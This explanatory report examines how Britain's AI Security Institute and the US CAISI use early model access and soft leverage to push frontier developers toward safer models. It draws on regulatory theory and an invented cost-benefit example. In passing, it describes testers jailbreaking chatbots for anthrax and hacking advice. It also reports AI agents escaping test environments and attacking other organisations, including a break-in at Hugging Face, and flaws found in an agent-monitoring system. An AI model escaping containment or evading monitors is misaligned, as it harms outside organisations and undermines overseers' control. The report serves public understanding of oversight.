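# How governments use early access to AI models to press developers for safer ones

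## What a safety institute is and what access it gets

A state safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without the power to regulate them. The two best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both work mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They often examine models before release, which they can do because developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agree to give them access. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, as The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

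### The two institutes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to that department's ministers. It tests models before and after release, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and supports outside research with more than £15 million in grants. Its stated aims include working with developers, researchers and other governments "to affect how AI is developed". AISI has close links to the prime minister. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advised Keir Starmer on AI when he was prime minister. In September 2026 she became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to a government AI Taskforce, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Two months later AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published a *Letter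 to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a budget of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. In May 2026, The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in all, slightly fewer than AISI's description implies. The New York Times also reported £360 million in government money, and a column in Mint, *AI oversight*, reported £240 million received in 2025. Given the annual budget of £66 million, both figures make sense only as totals over several years. The October 2026 Budget then added £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026) and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Neither article states how many years the new money covers, so £66 million remains the firmest annual figure.

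CAISI is much smaller than AISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Commerce Department. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put that at about an eighth of AISI's budget and called the center "tiny", though it gave no headcount. A bill in the House of Representatives would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. Until Congress passes such a law, an administration can rename or redirect the center by announcement.

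In autumn 2026 the current administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. President Trump had by then ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", as described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI is still the more familiar abbreviation, and it appears on most of the center's agreements and evaluations.

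CAISI's chain of command has also become less clear. Officially, the center reports through NIST to the commerce secretary. In October 2026, the news website The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross; CNA carried the report in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A month later, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both stories rely on anonymous sources, but they are consistent with each other. The center also has no permanent head. Its director Collin Burns left in April 2026, within days of being hired, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, which left NIST's director, Arvind Raman, in charge,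 according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why the center no longer released reports on the safety of particular AI systems. NIST still issues guidance, and on 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from an AI system.

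Neither institute can order a developer to do anything. AISI has no regulatory power, as The New York Times noted. CAISI's mandate, which NIST sets out in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make "voluntary agreements" with developers and to help industry write voluntary standards. Both institutes lack binding rules, meaning legal duties backed by a penalty or by a power to stop the activity. American car makers are subject to such rules and may not sell a new car that falls short of the federal safety standards. The institutes may instead have soft leverage, the power to change what a developer does without a legal right to order it. For example, when AISI's testers find a weakness in a model's defences and tell the company, the company tries to fix it and reports back, although no regulator has told it to.

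### From training to release

A frontier model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. The developer has it predict what comes next in text and other data, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. This phase can take months of computing and produces a model that has wide knowledge but isn't yet good at responding to what a user wants. The developer then trains the model on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

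An outsider could get access before or during training, by reading the training plan, asking what data the developer uses, or testing intermediate versions of the model. This would give the earliest warning, but it would also expose the developer's most valuable trade secrets. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers are not told how the top models are trained and created.

Developers next add safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. They usually build these in layers. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, such as one for the ingredients of anthrax, run separate programs that scan questions and answers for forbidden content, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. The refusal training is often part of the second phase of training, so the boundary between making a model and safeguarding it is blurred.

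What a tester can learn depends on which version of the model the developer provides. If a model with safeguards refuses a request, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the dangerous knowledge or is withholding it. Removing the safeguards lets the tester measure what the model can do, and therefore what an attacker could get from it by breaking the safeguards or stealing the weights. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

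Testing runs alongside all of this and increases as release approaches. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. In one AISI evaluation, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Testers evaluate safeguards by trying to defeat them. The New York Times watched four AISI experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot kept refusing, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

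Finally, the developer releases the model, sometimes to a few selected customers first. Most developers of frontier models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can still tighten a filter or withdraw the model later. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that option, because anyone can keep a copy. After release, many tests no longer need special permission. AISI examined publicly available models in April 2024, and CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026.

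Privileged access is access to a model, or to information about it, that the public and ordinary customers do not have. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave Mythos to AISI, the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Pre-release access, which is access to a model before its developer publishes it, is the kind of privileged access that matters most to the institutes. Privileged access can also be to a published model, such as a version with its filters switched off. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including those done before and after release, and some were of advanced models that the public had still not seen.

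Release is a natural deadline for outside testing, but some of the danger comes earlier. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for cases where AI agents, models that act on their own through software tools, take significant actions nobody told them to take. The guidance is aimed mainly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices include bringing in independent auditors and evaluators to check the developer's controls, and starting or resuming a training run, an evaluation or a deployment only once senior leaders accept the risk. Outsiders brought in to check those controls would be inspecting the company's precautions as much as its model.

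### Bletchley, the first agreements and the new names

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak later told The New York Times that they had described AI's abilities as accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them". The government was poorly placed to check this claim. When the investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to lead the new effort, the science department employed one AI researcher, according to his account in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

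That November Sunak announced the institute, now called the AI Safety Institute, at a summit at Bletchley Park. Eleven countries and the leading developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed there to collaborate on safety evaluations. Governments rely on this promise for early testing. By May 2024 Hogarth had more than 30 technical researchers and reported that they had tested one frontier model before its deployment. He wrote of "real engagement" from the companies but named neither the model nor its maker, so outsiders could not judge how far the companies had kept the promise.

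The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute under President Biden's 2023 executive order. In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The journalist Dan Raywood reported in *NIST Agrees Deal with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the agreements created a framework for access to new models before and after public release, and that the institute would tell the companies how they might make their models safer. The feedback is important because it let the institute use the access the companies had granted to ask for changes.

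Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's was first, becoming the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February. It would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave aside bias and freedom of speech, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change. The same announcement included an agreement between the government and Anthropic on using AI for economic growth, so the ministry AISI belongs to became a partner of a company whose models AISI tests.

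The American change, which MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* dates to 3 June, was sharper in tone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been justified as national security for too long. Under the remit in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess foreign as well as American systems, and serve as industry's main point of contact in government. The same center that asks developers for safer models would also represent the United States abroad against other countries' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

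The new name made less difference to the testing. FedScoop wrote in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* that the center's primary role appeared "more or less the same." The voluntary agreements and evaluations continued. The 2026 renaming changed even less on paper, since NIST kept the 2025 task list almost word for word and replaced "AI" with "SI".

### Access without powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its collaborations with AI companies give it "privileged access to their development approaches" and allow it to "support their safety-related decisions". The first claim seems to conflict with a report in The New York Times that AISI's researchers do not learn how the top models are made. Both can be true if "development approaches" covers such things as safeguards and safety plans and excludes training methods, but AISI does not define the phrase. Its role in safety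 decisions is also limited to support, because the developer makes them. The developer may hear the findings and release the model unchanged, or may withhold a model altogether, as AISI experienced in September 2026.

A government that learns early what a model can do has time to warn the people who must defend against it. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. But a government can know what a model can do and still have no influence over it, so it is less clear how early access helps a body without powers make the model safer.

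## Why a developer listens to a body that cannot compel it

When AISI or CAISI reports a flaw, the developer weighs the engineering time and any release delay the fix would require against the benefits of working with the institute and the possible consequences of refusing. Early access affects both the benefits and the consequences, because testers learn things about the model that the developer wants to know, and some that it would rather keep from others.

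### What the developer gains

The developer's most immediate gain is expert testing that taxpayers fund. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company's work with the two institutes began as consultations and grew into a partnership in which government teams tested its systems at various stages of development. Anthropic also gave the testers internal security information and data from classifiers, the programs that filter questions and answers. The testers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

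*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the AI Security Institute (AISI) with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. AISI's technical staff include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the column in Mint noted that many of them took a pay cut to join. A developer therefore gets the work of specialists it might otherwise have to hire away from its rivals, though its own engineers have to prepare versions of the model and answer questions. AISI says its work on safeguards is meant both to inform governments and to "help leading developers strengthen the security of their systems".

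A company can hire chemists and hackers, but that doesn't give it access to classified information. Anthropic said governments in particular bring "deep expertise in national security areas" to the work. AISI can draw on the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. Adam Beaumont was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ before serving as AISI's interim director.

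The clearest example of such knowledge reaching a product comes from another part of government, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear weapons stockpile. Anthropic worked with the NNSA on a classifier that identifies dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. Much of what makes these conversations dangerous is secret, so the company could not easily have worked out alone which ones to flag. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that Anthropic was already running the classifier on real conversations, that early data suggested it worked well by the company's own assessment, and that the company would share the approach with other developers through an industry body.

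Developers also gain credibility from outside testing. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists AISI, CAISI and the non-profit evaluator METR among the independent organisations that have tested its models. This credibility became more valuable in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic, which was considering selling shares to the public, responded by pointing to its testing for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Customers and investors have reason to discount a company's tests of its own product. Mint's columnist argued that AISI's tests deserve more trust because a state-backed agency has no commercial conflict of interest.

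Cooperating with the British institute has also been an easy way for developers to show ministers good faith since it opened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the institute on its first day, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023). At the end of November 2026, Andy Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis about the pace of AI research. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

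However, a developer's desire for credibility gives the institute less influence than it appears to. The developer earns most of that credibility by submitting to the tests, whether or not it acts on the results. If concern for its reputation is to make the model safer, the institute has to be able to tell someone when the developer doesn't fix a serious flaw.

### What a refusal can cost

In September 2026, Anthropic, which sells itself on safety, drew bad publicity and an unwelcome comparison with a competitor after the Financial Times reported that it had withheld its latest model from AISI. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions. A Cabinet Office spokesperson then told reporters that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

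The criticism was mild, though. In the answer that LBC quoted, Burnham spoke about AI's risks and benefits and did not criticize the company. The spokesperson added that AISI continued to "collaborate closely" with Anthropic. The episode also involved a refusal of access, which a journalist can easily understand. A developer that gives access and then ignores a finding is less likely to be exposed, because outsiders may never hear of the finding. Mint's columnist reported that AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements.

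A developer that refuses may also lose goodwill, and with it a minister's attention, a government contract, or a sympathetic hearing on another subject such as data centres. There is little evidence that this happens. The British government could have held back from its 2025 agreement with Anthropic. But when it had a chance to show displeasure, its spokesperson stressed how well the two sides worked together, and within three months the prime minister was consulting Amodei. The government wants AI companies to invest and sell their products in Britain, so ministers have reason to avoid quarrelling with one.

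Finally, a refusal might make a law more likely. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that the government would consider regulation to force pre-release testing if necessary. "Of course, we will look at it," he said, in remarks carried by ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation*. He added that he cared more about public safety than about the mechanism. This is a mild threat, since developers can avoid regulation by continuing to cooperate.

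In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers over access to models among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

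A developer has reason to doubt that such a law is close. A select committee can't make the government act. Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, and LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the party for not yet delivering it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said a backbencher's bill to prohibit superintelligence was unlikely to progress far without government support.

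The threat of legislation also depends on the developer disliking the law. Mint's columnist wrote that the leaders of AI companies want more government intervention, and that OpenAI had offered to report incidents to the US government. A company that already spends heavily on safety might welcome a rule that made its competitors do the same. It could still fear a badly drafted law, or one that let an official stop a release, but the mere prospect of legislation would not push it to accept an institute's advice.

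### What theory predicts

Economists and political scientists studied this kind of bargain long before AI, mostly in pollution control. Segerson and Miceli set out the central economic model in a working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), and then in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In the model, a regulator offers a firm a voluntary agreement to cut its pollution. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a mandatory cut, with a probability that both sides know.

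The firm gains from any agreement that costs less than the cost of the law multiplied by the probability that it passes. The regulator compares a certain but perhaps smaller cut in pollution with a chance of the larger cut that the law would bring. A voluntary agreement also lets the firm choose the cheapest method and saves the regulator administrative expense, so the two sides have a saving to share. Segerson and Miceli show that, with a single firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides.

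The firm generally agrees to a larger cut when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the cut can reach the level that is best for society, although the model doesn't guarantee it. If legislation is unlikely, the parties may still sign, but the firm will promise little. An agreement between an institute and a developer is therefore poor evidence that the developer has conceded much.

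The result changes when there are several firms. Each firm benefits if the industry's good behaviour prevents legislation, but each would rather leave that behaviour to the others. This free-riding can prevent an agreement. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that must meet a joint target to avoid an emissions tax. They found that a group of firms still has a reason to take part, even though others will free-ride.

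Few firms develop frontier AI, which should make free-riding harder. Everyone can see which developers cooperate, and a single large developer's refusal could provoke a law. An institute's requests are also specific to one company's model, so no rival can make the fix for it. But legislators judge the industry as a whole. The calls for tougher rules in summer 2026 followed incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, in which AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. A developer that had done everything AISI asked would have faced the same calls. Good conduct therefore only reduces the chance of a law, and the effect may be small.

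It matters more that most of the firms are foreign. Segerson and Miceli assume that the legislature can impose its law on the firm, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that most developers of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could still set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but a developer could avoid them by giving up its British customers, so a British law could cost it at most roughly the value of that business. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters are in London, though its parent company is American.

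Congress could bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google much more tightly than Parliament could, but the president has called fears about AI's risks a hoax and dismissed calls for a slowdown, as Mint's columnist reported. An American law could cost these companies a great deal, but a developer's decision to ignore CAISI seems unlikely to lead to one.

Firms can also lobby to make legislation less likely. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) includes this lobbying in its model instead of assuming a fixed probability of legislation, and it considers agreements that no court will enforce. Both changes bring the model closer to AI. A developer that can make a law less likely by lobbying has less need to do so by behaving well, and it can break a voluntary promise after the moment for legislation has passed.

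Evidence from pollution policy supports the emphasis on threats. Research summarised in Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* found that voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. The comparison with AI is imperfect because developers gain something from models that criminals can't easily misuse, while polluters usually gain little from cutting emissions.

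Political scientists call a similar idea the "shadow of hierarchy". Hierarchy here means the government's power to legislate, and firms that regulate themselves in its shadow do so because they expect the government to step in otherwise. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) studied European-level environmental policy to see whether industries need that shadow before they will make voluntary agreements. They found that the threat of legislation made industry willing to regulate itself.

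Héritier and Eckert start from technical fields where politicians rely on private firms because the firms know more. This describes AI well, although a government that employs its own testers depends on the firms somewhat less. Their argument also assumes a legislature with authority over the industry. In European environmental policy, the threatened law would cover a large market that the firms could hardly abandon. Britain alone is a smaller market, so its threat of legislation is weaker, and the threat applies mainly to what foreign developers sell there rather than to how they train their models at home. The small number of developers is less of a problem, since a government can threaten a few companies as easily as many.

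Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes how a regulator should use its powers, with enforcement arranged as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases end, the regulator persuades. If persuasion fails, it moves up to warnings, then to fines and prosecution, and at the top it can take away the firm's licence. It moves back down when the firm complies. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* had already called this kind of regulator a "Benign Big Gun". It can rely on persuasion because it has severe sanctions in reserve, but it also needs a range of milder ones, because firms know that a regulator whose only sanction is closure is unlikely to use it over a minor fault.

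The pyramid rests on three assumptions: that the two sides will meet again, that the regulator can see whether the firm has complied, and that the regulator can move to a harsher step. The first holds well for AI, since developers release new models every few months and want each one tested. There are also few developers, which makes it easier for AISI to remember how each behaved. The second holds as long as AISI can retest the model. The third fails because, until Parliament acts, AISI has no harsher step than persuading developers and perhaps publishing its findings. The regulator that the Commons committee proposed would supply the missing upper levels and leave AISI at the base.

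Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, counts an organisation as accountable only if an outside body can observe its conduct, require it to justify itself, and impose consequences. Early access lets an institute observe some of a developer's conduct, and regular meetings may give it some ability to demand justification. An institute without powers can't impose consequences by itself.

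The institute mostly has rewards to offer, but Braithwaite (2002) argues in *Rewards and Regulation* that punishment works better than reward in regulation. Firms respond well to rewards in competitive markets, he says, but a regulator has no competitors, and a firm offered a reward by one is tempted to manipulate the process to collect it. A safety institute is in a somewhat different position, because a developer may decline its help or go to another tester. Even so, a developer that wants credit for outside testing could still game the process by seeking the most favourable test it can get.

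### An invented example

A simple inequality brings these motives together. Suppose that AISI finds a weakness in a model and asks the developer to fix it. The developer makes the fix if

C ≤ B + pL + qR + A

where C is the cost of the fix and B is the fix's value to the firm itself, for example through less misuse to clean up later. L is what a new law would cost the firm, and p is the amount by which a refusal raises the chance of that law. R is the damage to the firm's reputation if the refusal becomes public, and q is the chance that it does. A is the value of the institute's future help, which the firm expects to lose if it refuses.

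All the numbers that follow are invented. Let B be £5 million, L £400 million, R £20 million and A £3 million, with p at 0.02 and q at 0.3. The threat of a law adds £8 million (pL) to the right-hand side, and the threat of publicity adds £6 million (qR). The right-hand side totals £22 million, so the developer makes a fix that costs £20 million. The table shows what happens when one of the numbers changes.

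| Situation | B | pL | qR | A | Total (£m) | Is a £20m fix made? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 22 | Yes |
| No chance of publication (q = 0) | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 16 | No |
| Law more likely (p = 0.05) | 5 | 20 | 6 | 3 | 34 | Yes |
| Law costs a foreign firm less (L = 100) | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 16 | No |

Small changes in politics can decide whether the developer makes the fix. With the starting values, it makes the £20 million fix if refusing would raise the chance of a law by at least 1.5 percentage points. A minister who sounds slightly more serious about legislation could increase the institute's influence more than a larger testing team would. A promise of complete confidentiality could reduce that influence enough for the developer to refuse the fix.

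Suppose instead that the only remedy is to delay the release, at a cost of £300 million. All the totals in the table are far below that. With the other starting values unchanged, a refusal would have to raise the chance of a law by 71.5 percentage points for the developer to accept the delay. Soft leverage of this size can persuade a developer to improve a filter or do another round of training, but not to postpone a valuable product for long, unless it already has its own reasons to do so.

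Developers need no pressure to make cheap fixes. If the repair costs £4 million, it is already worth more to the firm than it costs, so the developer makes it as soon as it learns of the flaw. The institute has still helped by finding the flaw, but it has not changed the developer's mind. A count of the flaws that developers fixed after an institute's report would mix these cases with those in which the institute persuaded a developer to make a fix it would not otherwise have made.

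The inequality treats the four motives as separate, although public criticism of a developer can also make a law more likely, as the questions in Parliament in September suggest. It also assumes that the firm agrees with the institute about how serious the flaw is. Developers told the Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law. A developer that thinks a flaw is trivial will set B close to zero. The institute may then first need to demonstrate the attack convincingly, which raises B without a threat.

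### What the developer can withhold

The developer has leverage too, because it can stop giving access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri no longer regard developers' goodwill as certain after a 17-day interruption in autumn 2026. Ministers also value the access. Narayan called Britain's early access to frontier models "really, really unique" and said only the United States also had it. A minister who is proud of the arrangement will not want the institute to risk it over one fix.

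The institute may therefore ask for less than it could get. In the invented example, the developer would accept a fix costing up to £22 million, but AISI doesn't know that figure because it doesn't know how much the company values its reputation or how likely it thinks a law is. If AISI asks for a £25 million fix, the developer refuses and may be slower to share the next model. If it asks for a £15 million fix, the developer agrees and keeps cooperating. A cautious institute will make the smaller request, even though the developer would have agreed to make the model safer than that.

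The same caution applies to publicity. Publishing a developer's refusal might help the institute prevail in one dispute, but it could lead that developer and others to share less in future. The threat of publication is most useful before the institute acts on it, but developers will stop believing it if the institute never does.

This restraint is hard for outsiders to detect because there is no record of requests the institute chose not to make. If a developer accepts nearly every recommendation, the institute may have great influence, or it may have learned to recommend only what the developer will accept. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what the testers wanted before they decided what to ask for.

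A developer that withdraws loses the institute's help and must explain itself to journalists and members of Parliament. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri see growing competition for AISI from other public bodies and from American non-profits, and a developer that can get similar testing elsewhere loses less by leaving. Knowledge from the security services is harder to replace. An institute can ask more of developers if its testers can find flaws that nobody else finds.

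## Agreeing the terms of access

What an institute's testers can find depends on its agreement with the developer. The two must settle how long before release to start testing, which version of the model to test, whether its safeguards are on, and what internal information the developer will share. They must also agree how to protect each other's secrets, who may publish what, and whether the developer must respond to the findings. Better terms for the institute can improve the tests, but the developer may want tighter confidentiality in exchange.

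### The American agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the agreements were for pre-release evaluations and targeted research, to assess what frontier models can do and to make AI more secure. They also cover assessments after release and support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

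By then CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The originals covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The new versions reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not say which clauses had changed. An institute can't assume it will keep the terms it has won, because a new government may reopen them, and the developer can then ask for changes too.

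The public knows the parties, the purposes and the general kinds of testing. NIST's announcement contains no number of days, no list of documents that a developer must share, no rule on publication and no duty to respond to findings. It is also unclear which of CAISI's usual practices the agreements entitle it to continue. CAISI has completed 40 or more evaluations, often of models with reduced safeguards, but developers may have had no obligation to allow any of them. NIST wrote that the agreements would drive "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that developers kept the final decision on fixes.

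### How many days

A longer access period lets testers try more attacks and gives the developer time to fix the flaws they find. In a hypothetical case, testing takes ten days, the developer needs seven to fix a flaw, and the testers need five to check the fix. Those 22 days would fit within a 30-day access period, but a 14-day period would end three days before the fix was ready.

A short visit also changes how testers work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than human researchers'.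 They were investigating an incident, but a government team testing a model before release, with a week and thousands of transcripts, would be in much the same position. Later that year one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had three weeks to attack OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

If testing starts early, the developer is still changing the model, so testers may spend their time on a version that differs from the one customers get. If the developer instead holds back a finished model until testing ends, it loses sales. An institute can reduce both problems by asking for an early version to learn from and a shorter period with the final one. CAISI did something similar with ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK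 AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was put together, and the team later attacked the released product.

### The government preview in the June 2026 order

One American arrangement does have a published length. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government an early look at what the order calls "covered frontier models".

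Whether a model is "covered" depends on its skill at cyber operations, which the agencies must develop a classified process to measure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then sets the threshold, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and others. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is only consulted on the design of the process and the framework, and the order does not name CAISI. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development crosses the threshold, and the agencies may share their assessments "as appropriate". A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the preview, so CAISI would have to get access to it under its own agreements.

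The preview lasts "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", so a developer could offer three days and still comply. The period ends when the first outside partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes it as a month of pre-publication access, which blurs the distinction between release to partners and release to the public, and reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, Trump had been due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

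The preview is legally voluntary. The order sets no penalty for declining it and states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. It also does not empower the government to demand a change or a delay after seeing the model. The government learns about the model early and chooses trusted partners jointly with the developer. In return, it must accept appropriate limits on how it uses and discloses what it sees.

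In practice a developer may feel less free. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but points to the government systems behind it, including the NSA's classified benchmarks. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), goes further. It argues that giving the government early access can help a company win public contracts, and that the state can also command what companies offer voluntarily. As an example, it cites Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directive to Anthropic on 12 June, ten days after the order, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic ended up suspending access for every customer.

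That directive rested on export controls and followed a dispute about a possible security flaw, so it is not evidence that the US government would punish a company for refusing a preview. It does show that the government has strong powers over developers that do not depend on the voluntary framework, and developers' lawyers will consider those powers when an official asks for 30 days of early access.

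### Which model, and how far inside it

An institute has to decide how much access to a model it needs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI paper by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), uses three levels taken from earlier work by Jacob Charnock and colleagues. With black-box access (AL1), the tester sends the model questions, reads its answers and gets basic documentation. With grey-box access (AL2), the tester gets some access to the model's inner workings, and might see the probability it gives to each possible next word or fine-tune it (train it a little further on chosen examples). White-box access (AL3) includes the weights, the training data, the activations (the numbers the network computes as it works) and internal documents, such as those explaining design choices.

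Black-box testing can reveal a dangerous answer, but testers can try only a limited number of questions and may misjudge why the model answered as it did. Grey-box access makes it easier to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. An attacker who steals a model could fine-tune it, so testers who can't may underestimate what the attacker would gain. Hurel and colleagues think white-box access probably gives the most accurate picture of risk. It also exposes the most valuable secrets, and an institute needs skilled people and a lot of computing power to use it.

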